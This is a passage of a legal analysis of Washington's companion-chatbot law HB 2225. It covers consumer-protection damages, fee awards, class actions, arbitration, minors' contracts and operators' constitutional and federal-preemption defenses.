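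The fourth plaintiff is a father who reads an operator's annual disclosure before choosing an app for his daughter. The disclosure states that trained staff review every conversation about suicide. He pays $120 for a year and later learns that the operator has no such staff. Because their reviews were part of the service he paid for, he can argue that he received a worse product than the operator described. Causation is his weakest element, since he has to prove that he read the disclosure before paying and that it affected his choice. An email to his wife about the reviewers would help a great deal.

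If the operator had described its staff truthfully and lied only about the number of referrals, his claim would be weaker. A false count resembles the false price history in *Montes*, because the app works the same way whatever the number is. He could argue that the count indicated how well the safety system worked, and so affected the app's value. But a referral count is poor evidence of safety, so he might struggle to show that the true figure would have made the app worth less than $120.

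If the operator published nothing, the father could easily prove the violation but would have even more trouble proving causation. He would have to show that he looked for the disclosure, or would have seen it, and that reading it would have stopped him from paying. Most parents who subscribed without looking could not truthfully say this. A researcher who spends money investigating an operator with no disclosure has a similar problem, because expenses the researcher would have incurred anyway do not count. Someone who reads a false disclosure and spends nothing has no injury.

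## What plaintiffs can recover, alone or in a class

A plaintiff who proves all five elements of a CPA claim can obtain actual damages, an injunction, and the costs of the lawsuit, including a reasonable attorney's fee. The judge may also raise the damages to as much as three times the actual loss. All of these remedies come from the CPA, because HB 2225 has none of its own.

HB 2225 does not provide statutory damages, which are a fixed sum per violation that a plaintiff can collect without proving the amount lost. The overview in Gluck's chart wrongly lists Washington among the states that have them, but the chart's own entry on enforcement is correct. An article on LexBlog also notes that the law has no statutory damages, and traces its private right of action to the My Health My Data Act, Washington's health privacy law.

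### Trebling and the $25,000 cap

The father who was falsely promised crisis reviewers paid $10 a month for the app for a year, or $120. If a court refunds the whole price, his actual damages are $120, and trebling could raise them to at most $360. But after *Montes*, an operator would argue that he lost only the difference in value between the app he was promised and the one he got. Under that measure, if an app without reviewers is worth $90 a year, his actual damages are $30, and trebling could raise them to at most $90.

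The judge decides whether to treble damages, and RCW 19.86.090 gives no criteria for that decision. In a defective clothes dryer case that later reached the Washington Court of Appeals, the jury set the CPA damages at $537,612 and the trial judge declined to increase them.

The cap matters only for large losses. Suppose a 16-year-old spends $15,000 of his mother's money on gifts that his companion describes as the price of staying with him. Three times that amount is $45,000, but the Washington State Legislature provided that "such increased damage award" may not exceed $25,000. That phrase could mean the amount the judge adds, or it could mean the whole award after the increase:

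| Actual damages | Three times that | Most she can get if the cap limits the added amount | Most she can get if the cap limits the whole award |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $120 | $360 | $360 | $360 |
| $15,000 | $45,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| $30,000 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $30,000 |

The mother should be able to get up to $40,000, because the cap very probably limits only the added amount. The best evidence is the Washington Court of Appeals' *Smith v. Behr Process Corp* (2002), a class action over wood coatings that allegedly let mildew grow on people's houses. The cap was then $10,000, and the jury awarded each class representative between $14,454 and $87,818. Every award was already over $10,000, so a cap on the whole award would have ruled out any increase. The trial judge still added up to $10,000 in treble damages for each representative, and the appeals court affirmed. The law firm Stritmatter's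 *$67.5M Verdict* gives their totals as $24,000 to $97,000, which fits the jury's figures plus $10,000.

Lawyers writing about the current cap mostly read it as limiting only the amount added to actual damages. NWSidebar's *Court of Appeals Finds Fee Dispute Alone Doesn’t Support Consumer Protection Act* (2016), a post on the state bar association's blog, describes treble damages as running "to $25,000 beyond actual damages". The summary of the 2009 amendment in the Washington State Legislature's *SSB 5531* (2009) describes discretion to award "up to $25,000 in damages", which could be misread as a limit on actual damages too. Legislative staff wrote the summary, and it carries a warning that it is not a statement of legislative intent.

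Trebling adds twice the actual loss, so the cap reduces awards only when the loss exceeds $12,500. Very few people will spend that much on a chatbot, so for nearly everyone, damages are limited by the size of the loss rather than by the cap.

### Why a lawyer might take a $120 case

No lawyer would take the father's case for a share of $360, but the operator may also have to pay his attorney's fees, which can far exceed the damages. In *Banuelos v. TSA Washington*, according to Leagle's summary, a car dealer failed to return a couple's $1,000 down payment check and their trade-in within the three days that state law allowed. The trial court awarded the couple $4.27 in damages, tripled that to $12.81, and added $90,125 for attorney's fees. The dealer appealed.

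To set the fee, the judge multiplies the hours reasonably spent by a reasonable hourly rate, and may then adjust the result for the risk the lawyer took. In *Smith*, the trial judge multiplied the fee for the riskier part of the case by 1.5. Suppose the father's lawyer spends 100 hours at $400 an hour. The basic fee is $40,000, and multiplying all of it by 1.5 would make it $60,000.

The lawyer recovers fees only by winning. With the adjustment, a lawyer who wins two such cases out of three earns an average of $40,000 per case, the same as for ordinary hourly work. One who wins half would earn more from paying clients. Fee recovery therefore makes strong small claims worth bringing but does much less for weak ones. The father with an email about the reviewers might find a lawyer, but the subscriber who knew her companion was an AI and enjoyed it for a year probably would not.

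Beresford Law's *Washington’s Unfair Business Practices Act* calls the fee clause a "one-way street" because, under it, a plaintiff who wins can recover attorney's fees from the operator, but an operator that wins can't recover its own. An operator facing a strong $120 claim would be wise to refund the money early, before the plaintiff's lawyer bills many hours.

Courts don't award fees for every hour, however. In *Smith*, the trial judge awarded $2,053,688 in fees under the CPA, but the appeals court sent the award back because the judge had not separated work on the CPA claim from work on the other claims. A family that combines a CPA claim with a personal injury claim should ask its lawyers to record their time on each claim separately from the start.

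A plaintiff who has suffered an economic loss can also sue for an injunction alone and still recover fees. An order to display the missing notices could help every user in Washington, so an injunction may be the most valuable remedy in a small case. The plaintiff would have to file in superior court, because the CPA limits claims in district court, which handles smaller cases, to damages and fees.

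Under RCW 19.86.120, plaintiffs have four years after a claim accrues to sue for damages. A subscriber may be able to argue that each monthly charge starts its own four-year period, but counting from the first charge is safer. Someone who began paying on March 1, 2027 should plan to sue before March 1, 2031.

### What Oregon and California would pay

Oregon and California both set minimum damages. Oregon's SB 1546 lets a plaintiff recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and Section 22605 of California's *SB 243* uses the same formula. Their rules on legal fees differ slightly. A California plaintiff can recover fees as part of the relief, while an Oregon court "may" award them.

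The subscriber who paid $180 for a companion that never showed her a notice probably wouldn't do much better in those neighboring states. Plaintiffs can recover money there for a violation, but she probably couldn't prove one. Both states require a notice for adults only where a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, and her app openly sold AI companions. In Washington, she could prove a violation but would probably recover no money.

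The result changes if the app had hidden that its companions were AI and hers had told her it was a nurse:

| | Washington | Oregon | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app openly sells AI companions | Probably nothing; at most $165 for the eleven renewals, or $495 trebled | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| The app passes its companion off as a person | $180, or up to $540 trebled | At least $1,000 | At least $1,000 |

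The total could be far more than the minimum. PYMNTS's *Oregon Advances AI Chatbot Law With Private Liability Provision* points out that Oregon's law does not define how to count violations. If she had 200 conversations without a notice and each counted as a separate violation, she could claim $200,000 over a $180 subscription. A judge might well be reluctant to award that much, but the possibility would still affect the operator's settlement offer.

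The difference is even greater for the man whose free app ignored his suicidal messages. He can recover nothing under Washington's CPA because he has no injury to business or property. Oregon also allows claims for "other injury in fact", which probably includes serious distress, so he could seek at least $1,000 there. He would still have to show that the distress resulted from the violation. California requires only "injury in fact", without mentioning money or property.

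Washington residents can't simply choose Oregon's more favorable law, since its duties concern users in Oregon. The comparison mostly matters to operators, who should expect plaintiffs' lawyers to prefer clients in the other two states when the violation is clear and the loss is small. Oregon also relies more on private suits because, according to Miller Nash, its Attorney General cannot enforce SB 1546. A violation therefore has no legal consequence under that law unless a user sues.

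### When a user is injured or dies

The CPA excludes losses such as medical bills, lost earnings and pain, so a family whose child has been hurt or has died will usually have to sue on other grounds. The main options in Washington are negligence and product liability lawsuits, which can both compensate for these losses.

In a negligence case, the family must prove that the operator failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. HB 2225 can help with the first part, because under RCW 5.40.050 a jury may consider the breach of a statute as evidence of negligence. Breaching HB 2225 is not automatically negligence, since RCW 5.40.050 reserves that treatment for rules on electrical fire safety, smoke alarms, sterilizing needles for tattooing and similar work, and drunk or drugged driving.

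Before 1986, the court explained in *Mathis v. Ammons*, a plaintiff could win by proving a violation of a relevant statute, causation and damages, without separately proving a lack of ordinary care. Under today's rule, a family could prove a violation and still lose if the jury decided that the operator had been reasonably careful in other ways. That seems unlikely if the app had no crisis protocol at all, but it is easier to imagine if the operator had a protocol and the dispute is over whether its methods were good enough.

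A statute counts as evidence only if it is relevant to the injury. Among other things, it must have been meant to prevent the harm that occurred or to address the hazard behind it, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report* on a proposal to bring back part of the old rule. Families should be able to show this for the crisis protocol, because HB 2225's findings name self-harm and suicide. A missing annual disclosure would be much harder to connect to an injury.

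RCW 5.40.050 covers any "duty imposed by statute", which includes the duties in sections 3 to 5. An operator might argue that a violation is unlawful only for CPA purposes, because section 6 declares it unlawful "for the purpose of applying the consumer protection act". This argument is weak because sections 3 to 5 impose the duties before section 6 mentions the CPA.

Causation will probably be the hardest part to prove. If the chatbot failed to offer a hotline, the family has to persuade a jury that offering one would probably have prevented the death. A chatbot that encouraged suicide or explained a method is easier to connect to the death.

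A product liability claim depends on whether the chatbot was defective, for example because its design was unreasonably dangerous or its warnings were inadequate. Washington's product liability act, chapter 7.72 RCW, replaces most negligence claims over products, so a family would usually plead both product liability and negligence and let the court decide which applies. A jury may consider violations of legislative standards in a product liability case too. A court would first have to decide whether a chatbot is a "product", since the act was written with physical objects in mind. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the design of Character.AI's app to proceed, but that ruling does not bind Washington's courts.

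Plaintiffs in these lawsuits cannot recover attorney's fees or treble damages under the CPA, and Washington generally does not allow punitive damages. Lawyers take these cases for a share of the award, which works when the harm is grave and the potential award is large. Someone with a few hundred dollars in therapy bills may therefore have no practical remedy.

Families also have less time to sue for negligence. Perkins Coie's *Business Torts* (2023) gives the limit as three years, compared with four under the CPA. The time usually doesn't start running for a child until the child turns 18, but this delay may not apply to the parents' own claims.

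A family can bring a CPA claim for the subscription and an injury claim in the same lawsuit, but it can't collect twice for the same loss. In the dryer case, the jury awarded the same amount on the product claim and the CPA claim, and found that one duplicated the other. The CPA claim was still worth bringing because the trial judge awarded $627,982.62 in fees and costs. The manufacturer appealed.

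### Which users could sue together

A class action lets one or more people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. It suits small losses, and Washington's courts have been fairly open to such suits. *Peterson v. Kitsap Community Federal Credit Union*, a Washington Court of Appeals case, was a Consumer Protection Act class action involving 429 people and a $26 charge, or $11,154 in total.

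Washington's Civil Rule 23 lets a judge certify a class if it has too many members to join individually, the members share at least one question of law or fact, and their representatives have typical claims and will protect everyone's interests. In most cases over money, the shared questions must also predominate over the individual ones, and a class action must be the best way to resolve the dispute.

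Courts can apply these tests generously, as they did in *Smith*. The appeals court upheld a class of people in 19 counties who had used the wood coatings, even though their houses and damages differed. The jury approved tables for calculating what each person was owed. The appeals court also held that a judge may treble damages for class members who never appeared in court. Stritmatter reports that the case settled for $67.5 million.

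A chatbot class would often be harder to certify. The coatings allegedly failed for everyone in much the same way, but a missing notice may have misled only a small share of users. The operator would argue that the court must ask each subscriber whether they knew they were talking to an AI and whether they would have stopped paying. After *Montes*, it would also argue that most subscribers got what they paid for. Morgan Lewis advises defendants to raise these points when opposing certification, and to test whether plaintiffs can reliably measure any "price premium" they claim to have paid.

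Subscribers to the app that falsely claimed to have reviewers would have a better chance of certifying a class. The operator made the same false statement to all of them and failed to provide the same service. An economist could estimate how much less the app was worth without reviewers and apply that figure to every subscriber. Causation would still vary, because many subscribers never read the page containing the claim. The class would be stronger if the operator had put the claim on the payment screen, where every subscriber would have seen it before paying.

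The best class may be minors whose companion chatbots asked them for gifts. The operator's records would show each request and any purchase that followed, so plaintiffs would not have to rely on memory. Whether the operator took reasonable measures against such requests has the same answer for the whole class. The amounts would differ by user, but *Smith* suggests that this is not a serious obstacle.

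Duane Young, who lost his lawsuit over Toyota's missing temperature display, had also hoped to represent a class. According to the Washington Court of Appeals' opinion in *Young v. Toyota Motor Sales*, the trial court refused to certify the class, so Young had to pursue his small loss alone.

### Federal court

Many of these cases would end up in federal court. Under the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, a federal court can hear a class action if more than $5 million is at stake, the class has at least 100 members, and at least one member is a citizen of a different state from a defendant. The plaintiff in *Domson v Behr Process Corp* (2017), another lawsuit against the coatings company under Washington's consumer protection laws, relied on this act to file in federal court. An operator sued in state court can use the act to move the case to federal court.

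At $120 each, 41,667 subscribers would have claims totaling more than $5 million. If the complaint asks for treble damages, 13,889 may be enough. A California company with a popular app could therefore expect to have the choice, but a small developer probably would not.

Federal courts also require plaintiffs to have standing, which means a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that every class member must have such an injury to recover damages. This should make little difference in a CPA case, because anyone who meets Washington's requirement of an economic loss will usually have standing. It matters more for the $1,000 payments in Oregon and California. If an operator moves such a case to federal court and then shows that nobody suffered a concrete injury, the court may send it back to state court.

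A plaintiff seeking an injunction in federal court must also show a real risk of future harm. Someone who has permanently deleted the app may have trouble doing so.

### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

A court may first have to decide whether the user can sue at all, because many apps' terms of service require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator and give up class actions. OpenAI's 2025 terms for US consumers included both requirements, but let users opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account. Operators revise their terms often, so a plaintiff should find the version that applied to them.

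In *Scott v. Cingular Wireless* (2007), Washington's Supreme Court refused to enforce a class waiver against phone customers with small CPA claims. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrides state rules of that kind. Courts will therefore usually enforce a class waiver in a valid arbitration clause, so even the strongest class described above could fail if its members accepted such a clause when they signed up.

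An arbitrator can normally award the same CPA damages and fees as a judge, though only to the person who brought the claim. Contract terms that limit these remedies are more vulnerable to challenge than arbitration clauses. Smith Freed's *Washington Case Law Update* describes *Riley v. Iron Gate Self Storage* (2017), in which a storage company's contract capped damages at $5,000. The Court of Appeals held that a limit violates public policy if it seriously impairs a private CPA claim. Chatbot companies often limit their liability to about what the user has paid, and a plaintiff could use *Riley* to argue that such a limit can't rule out treble damages or fees.

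An operator can also lose the right to arbitrate. In *Saili v. Parkland Auto Center*, a couple sued a car dealer after it repossessed their vehicle, and the Washington Court of Appeals held that the dealer had waived the arbitration clause in its contract.

### Contracts with minors

The rules are better for minors, who can usually cancel ("disaffirm") a contract because of their age. Under RCW 26.28.030, they must do this within a reasonable time after turning 18 and return whatever they still have from the deal. Validly cancelling the contract should also cancel its arbitration clause and class waiver.

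Disaffirming can also be easier than suing under the CPA. The 15-year-old who bought ten digital roses for $50 could cancel the purchases and ask for his money back without having to prove that the operator's safeguards were unreasonable or explain what the roses were worth. He would give up the chance of treble damages, but getting $50 back without a dispute is better than having to sue for $150.

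A minor who lied about their age can't disaffirm a contract if the lie gave the company good reason to believe they were an adult, under RCW 26.28.040. The lie also makes it harder to show that the operator "knows" the user is a minor under HB 2225. But if an operator's records show that it knew a user was 15, it can hardly claim that it believed the user was an adult. Those records can therefore help the plaintiff both disaffirm the contract and prove the violation.

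A parent who opened the account, or accepted the terms for the child, may have to arbitrate because the parent is an adult with their own contract. Some courts have also held minors to a website's terms because they kept using the service. In September 2025, a mother told a US Senate hearing that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration under terms her son accepted at 15.

### Mass arbitration

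Plaintiffs' lawyers have used arbitration clauses against companies by filing thousands of individual arbitration claims at once instead of one class action. The company usually has to pay most of the fees in consumer and employment arbitration, so it can owe millions of dollars before anyone considers whether the claims have merit.

In 2020, a federal judge in California ordered DoorDash to arbitrate separately with 5,010 couriers. At $1,900 per case, the filing fees came to about $9.5 million. If 5,010 chatbot subscribers each claimed $120, their claims would total $601,200, and the same fees would cost the operator almost sixteen times as much. Refunding every subscriber would cost less, whether or not they could have proved an injury.

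Companies have rewritten their terms in response. OpenAI's 2025 terms grouped similar claims by the same lawyers into batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one set of fees for each batch. Under those terms, the 5,010 claims would form 101 batches and cost $191,900 in filing fees, at $1,900 per batch. An operator whose terms are older, or were copied from another company's without the batching clause, is much more exposed to this tactic.

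In mass arbitration, lawyers have to find and sign up each user individually and should check that each has a plausible claim, while a class action usually includes everyone who doesn't opt out. Mass arbitration is therefore a modest threat to an app with only a few hundred paying users in Washington.

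## Defenses operators can raise

Many private claims will fail because the plaintiff lost no money, and arbitration clauses will keep others out of court. An operator can also argue that the Constitution or a federal statute makes one of the law's duties unenforceable. This defense works against the Attorney General too, and it can succeed even when the violation is obvious. The First Amendment gives operators their most promising arguments, but these arguments are much stronger against some duties than others.

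### The "not human" notice

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak, so an operator could object to having to announce every three hours that its chatbot is not a person. FIRE, a free speech group, has raised First Amendment objections to New York's companion chatbot rules, which also require such reminders.

Washington's best answer comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). There the US Supreme Court let states require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, if the requirement serves a legitimate aim and is not unduly burdensome. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Washington, has read this rule broadly. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), it let Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on radiation from phones.

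An operator challenging HB 2225's chatbot notice under the First Amendment would do better to argue that the notice is pointless than to object to its content, since nobody disputes that a chatbot is a machine and the law lets operators choose their own wording. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a compelled notice partly because the state's reason for it was hypothetical. An app that advertises an "AI girlfriend" could argue that none of its adult users mistake the chatbot for a person.

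California and Oregon avoid most of this argument because they kept the "reasonable person" condition that Washington's legislators dropped. Washington can still cite the legislature's finding that chatbots may blur the line between human and artificial interaction for minors. It can also argue that a user four hours into a conversation may need a reminder that the chatbot is artificial, even if they knew this at the start. The notice requirement will probably survive, but the state will find it hardest to defend for adults who chose an openly artificial companion.

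Lawsuits over social media warning labels could change this forecast. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced a suit by the technology trade group NetChoice against a New York law that requires mental health warnings. NetChoice compared the law to a Colorado measure that a court has already blocked, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reported that the group is also challenging California's warning law in federal court there. An appeal in that case would go to the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in Washington. However, the warning labels take a position on the disputed question of how social media affects mental health, while the statement "this is an AI" does not.

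HB 2225 also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human. States may forbid misleading statements about a product, so the First Amendment would give little protection to an operator whose chatbot told a paying customer it was a nurse. The duty is harder to defend when it is applied to fiction. If an adult asks for a detective story and the detective says he is only human, nobody has been deceived, and the operator could ask a court to exempt such cases.

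### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

A notice is the company's own statement, but the limits on what a chatbot may say raise the further question of whether model-generated text counts as speech.

The leading decision came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother's lawsuit over her son's death. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred all private tort claims. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in central Florida, refused to dismiss the case on that ground. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling.

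The think tank TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends First Amendment protection for AI output and warns that government control over it could distort what people learn about the world. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* raises the question of who is speaking when a chatbot replies. It contrasts chatbots with bookstores, which do not encourage children to fall in love with them or keep secrets from their parents.

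TechFreedom's argument is strongest for a general assistant that explains history or politics. It is weaker for a companion chatbot that acts hurt when a twelve-year-old logs off, because that reply doesn't clearly express any person's views. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the question. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated social media companies' choices about what to show users as protected expression, but Justice Barrett wrote separately that the answer might differ when a company leaves those choices to AI.

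An operator can strengthen its claim by using the system prompt to show that its staff wrote the companion's personality and wanted it to speak that way. But a plaintiff could use the same prompt to prove that the operator designed the manipulation.

### Limits on replies to minors

If a court treats chatbot replies as speech, the state will usually have to show that a rule about their content serves a compelling interest by the narrowest workable means. Courts accept that protecting children is a compelling interest, so the parties would mostly argue about whether the rule is narrow enough.

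The limit on sexually explicit content is the hardest for operators to challenge. *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) lets states keep minors from material that is obscene for their age, even if adults may buy it. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court let Texas require pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. But HB 2225 does not define "sexually explicit", so an operator could object that the limit also covers a frank answer to a sixteen-year-old's question about contraception.

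"Suggestive dialogue" is much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because many novels for teenagers contain it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that is unprotected only for children.

The state would probably defend the limits on manipulation as rules about how a product treats a child rather than about ideas. This argument is stronger for some techniques than for others. A companion chatbot's statement that it will leave unless the child buys it roses is a sales pitch, and a misleading one if the chatbot would have stayed anyway. Praise is ordinary expression, so the state would have to explain why a chatbot may not give a child too much of it.

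Courts have recently ruled differently on laws about minors and social media. In February 2026, a federal judge found that NetChoice was likely to win its First Amendment case against Virginia's one-hour default limit (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). In June, the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio on a law restricting minors, a decision Masnick and Gellis attribute to "moral panic" (*Netchoice stories*).

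The Ninth Circuit's own decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025) matters more in Washington. The court mostly refused to block California's limits on personalized feeds for minors, but it blocked a rule about displaying "like" counts. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025) reported that Meta, TikTok, Google and YouTube then filed separate suits arguing that the limits violate the First Amendment as applied to them.

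HB 2225 is milder than these laws in that it does not limit how long minors may use a chatbot or require them to get a parent's permission. It is also hard to strike down in full, because under *Moody* a company that challenges an entire law on free speech grounds must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. An operator would often do better to wait until someone sues over a particular conversation and then argue that the First Amendment protects that conversation.

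### Self-harm content and adults

For users of every age, the crisis protocol must include reasonable measures to prevent content "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm". The Minnesota Supreme Court's *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) shows why this requirement could be open to challenge. The defendant had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. The court struck down the parts of Minnesota's law that made it a crime to advise or encourage suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting suicide, even when the assistance consists only of words.

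By that reasoning, Washington could more easily defend a rule against giving a suicidal person instructions than one against describing self-harm to a crime novelist. But Minnesota was threatening a person with prison, whereas HB 2225 requires a company to take precautions with a product. I expect a court to uphold the duty for users who appear to be in danger and to read it narrowly for everyone else.

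### Publishing the protocol and the count

Operators' best authority against the annual disclosure is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year to the state's Attorney General on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and how many posts they had flagged. The Ninth Circuit held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies take positions on contested political questions. It applied strict scrutiny instead of the lenient *Zauderer* test. In 2025, California agreed to stop enforcing the requirements.

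A few weeks before *X Corp.*, the same court had also ruled against California's requirement that online businesses write reports on the risks their designs posed to children. An operator could argue that HB 2225 likewise makes it discuss a sensitive subject in categories the state chose, since it can't count referrals without deciding which users sounded suicidal.

The state can persuasively reply that HB 2225 requires an operator to describe, in its own words, safeguards it already has and to count messages it sent. The law doesn't require an opinion on whether the product is dangerous. Suicide prevention is also far less politically divisive than deciding what counts as misinformation.

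An operator might argue that the count is not "purely factual" because a high number can make a careful company look dangerous. But the operator can print an explanation beside the number. The disclosure requirement will probably survive this challenge, though *X Corp.* makes that less certain than it is for the notice.

### Vague terms

Due process forbids laws so unclear that ordinary people can't tell what they prohibit, or that officials can enforce however they like. Reason Foundation objected that HB 2225 leaves "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise" undefined, so courts will have to argue over tone, context and intent. It predicted that operators would restrict harmless conversations as a result. The Supreme Court explained in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses but less in laws that may interfere with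 speech, and HB 2225 arguably fits both categories.

Operators can argue that the law doesn't always make clear what they must guard against. For example, if a chatbot tells a girl that she is the cleverest person it has talked to all week, it isn't obvious whether the praise is excessive. The usual reply is that an operator only has to take "reasonable measures", and juries apply standards of reasonableness every day. This answers the argument only in part, because "reasonable" describes the precautions, not what they must prevent.

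The state can more easily defend the term "praise" against a vagueness challenge because praise counts only if it is "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". An operator that can show it had no such design has a defense under the law itself and does not need a constitutional argument. "Suggestive dialogue" has no similar qualifier and is the term a court would be most likely to find too vague.

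Even then, not every operator could benefit. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that someone whose own conduct a law clearly covers cannot challenge the law as vague when applied to others. An operator that knowingly provides a thirteen-year-old with a chatbot boyfriend would therefore fail if it argued that "suggestive" is unclear in borderline cases.

Reason Foundation called the notice and the crisis protocol "far more concrete". The state could quote that against an operator that argued these requirements were vague. Reason Foundation also proposed a defense for companies that took reasonable steps to give the notice, keep their chatbots from claiming to be human and refer suicidal users to help. Legislators left it out of the final law. The defense would not have helped much with the disputed terms, because it excluded violations of the limits on sexual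 content and manipulation.

More ambitiously, an operator could challenge the definition of a companion chatbot, since every duty depends on it. The maker of a general assistant with memory could argue that nobody can tell when software becomes "able to sustain a relationship". A judge would more likely interpret the phrase, perhaps narrowly, than strike down the law.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute from 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of content someone else provided. It is the main reason people usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. It also overrides inconsistent state laws, so it could block HB 2225 claims based on what a chatbot wrote.

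To claim immunity under Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, an operator would have to argue that the chatbot's words came from someone else, for instance because the model recombines text by millions of authors in response to a user's prompt. This is difficult to argue because Section 230 treats a company as a provider of content if it is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing it, and a company whose model composes a new sentence seems at least partly responsible for that sentence.

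The Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) supports that view. A roommate-finding site lost its Section 230 protection for discriminatory questions that it wrote and required users to answer, but kept it for what users wrote in a blank text box. At the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not cover AI-generated content, but his remark is not binding.

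There is little direct authority on whether Section 230 covers text from a company's own model. The ruling in *Garcia* concerned the First Amendment and product liability. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia case over a false accusation that ChatGPT had invented, OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law. Neither decision was based on Section 230.

Two kinds of operator have a somewhat better argument:

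- A platform where users write the characters can say that another user supplied the offensive part. This could protect it against a claim about a character's written description, but much less against one about replies its model made up.
- A small company that builds its app on another firm's model can say that the supplier wrote the replies. A plaintiff would answer that the company's own instructions shaped them.

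An operator that defends a chatbot's reply as its own protected speech will also struggle to argue under Section 230 that someone else provided it. Section 230 offers little defense against the law's requirements for notices, crisis referrals and annual disclosure, because an operator can meet them without removing anything another person wrote.

### Federal preemption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* reported in September 2026 that no federal law governed AI systems or their developers. Federal preemption is therefore a weak defense to HB 2225 as of early December, although Congress could change that.

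President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025 cannot by itself cancel Washington's statute, because it is an order to federal officials. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funds. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, made the broader argument that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

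The order also asked for a proposed federal law that would override state AI laws, except for child safety protections. This exception gives HB 2225 only limited protection, because it does not restrict the task force's lawsuits and much of HB 2225 protects adults.

The Justice Department set up the task force on January 9, 2026 (JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*). On April 24, the department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court ruled.

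That case is a poor model for challenging HB 2225. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law* reports that the department objected, among other things, to an exemption for AI used to increase diversity, and HB 2225 has no similar exemption. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI's own claims relied heavily on the First Amendment, which makes them a closer model.

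The task force could also argue that HB 2225 unconstitutionally burdens trade between states. The Supreme Court made such claims harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the farms were in other states. HB 2225 applies to chatbots available to users in Washington. The annual count is the part most vulnerable to this argument, if a court reads it to include users worldwide.

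On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which laws like Colorado's are preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme, Broadband Breakfast reports. A policy statement doesn't bind courts. HB 2225's truthful notice also seems unlikely to conflict with the work of a commission whose job includes preventing deception.

### Bills in Congress

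Several pending bills would affect state AI laws, but most would still allow HB 2225. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting obligations on AI developers. It would preserve generally applicable law, protections for minors, and rules for deployers, the companies that put AI systems into use.

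Under that text, a company that both develops a model and offers it as a companion might argue that Washington's annual disclosure requirement is a forbidden transparency rule. The state could answer that the requirement applies to the company as an operator. In November, Trahan proposed going further by letting any state law stand if it is more protective than the federal one.

The KIDS Act, a child safety package the House passed in summer 2026, would set a federal minimum and let states go further. Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval* notes that it omits language preempting state AI laws. Opponents still worry about preemption. In Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington argued that the bill's wording would have prevented major lawsuits against social media companies, while Representative Frank Pallone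 said it was written to protect stronger state laws. If Cantwell is right, claims about manipulative design would be most at risk.

Other federal proposals would overlap with HB 2225. The SAFE BOTs Act would require chatbots to disclose to minors that they are AI and to give a crisis hotline to those who mention suicide, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup Recap*. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes a Senate bill with similar aims, the SAFE KIDS Act. An operator could usually obey both the federal and Washington rules, so overlap alone should not displace Washington's.

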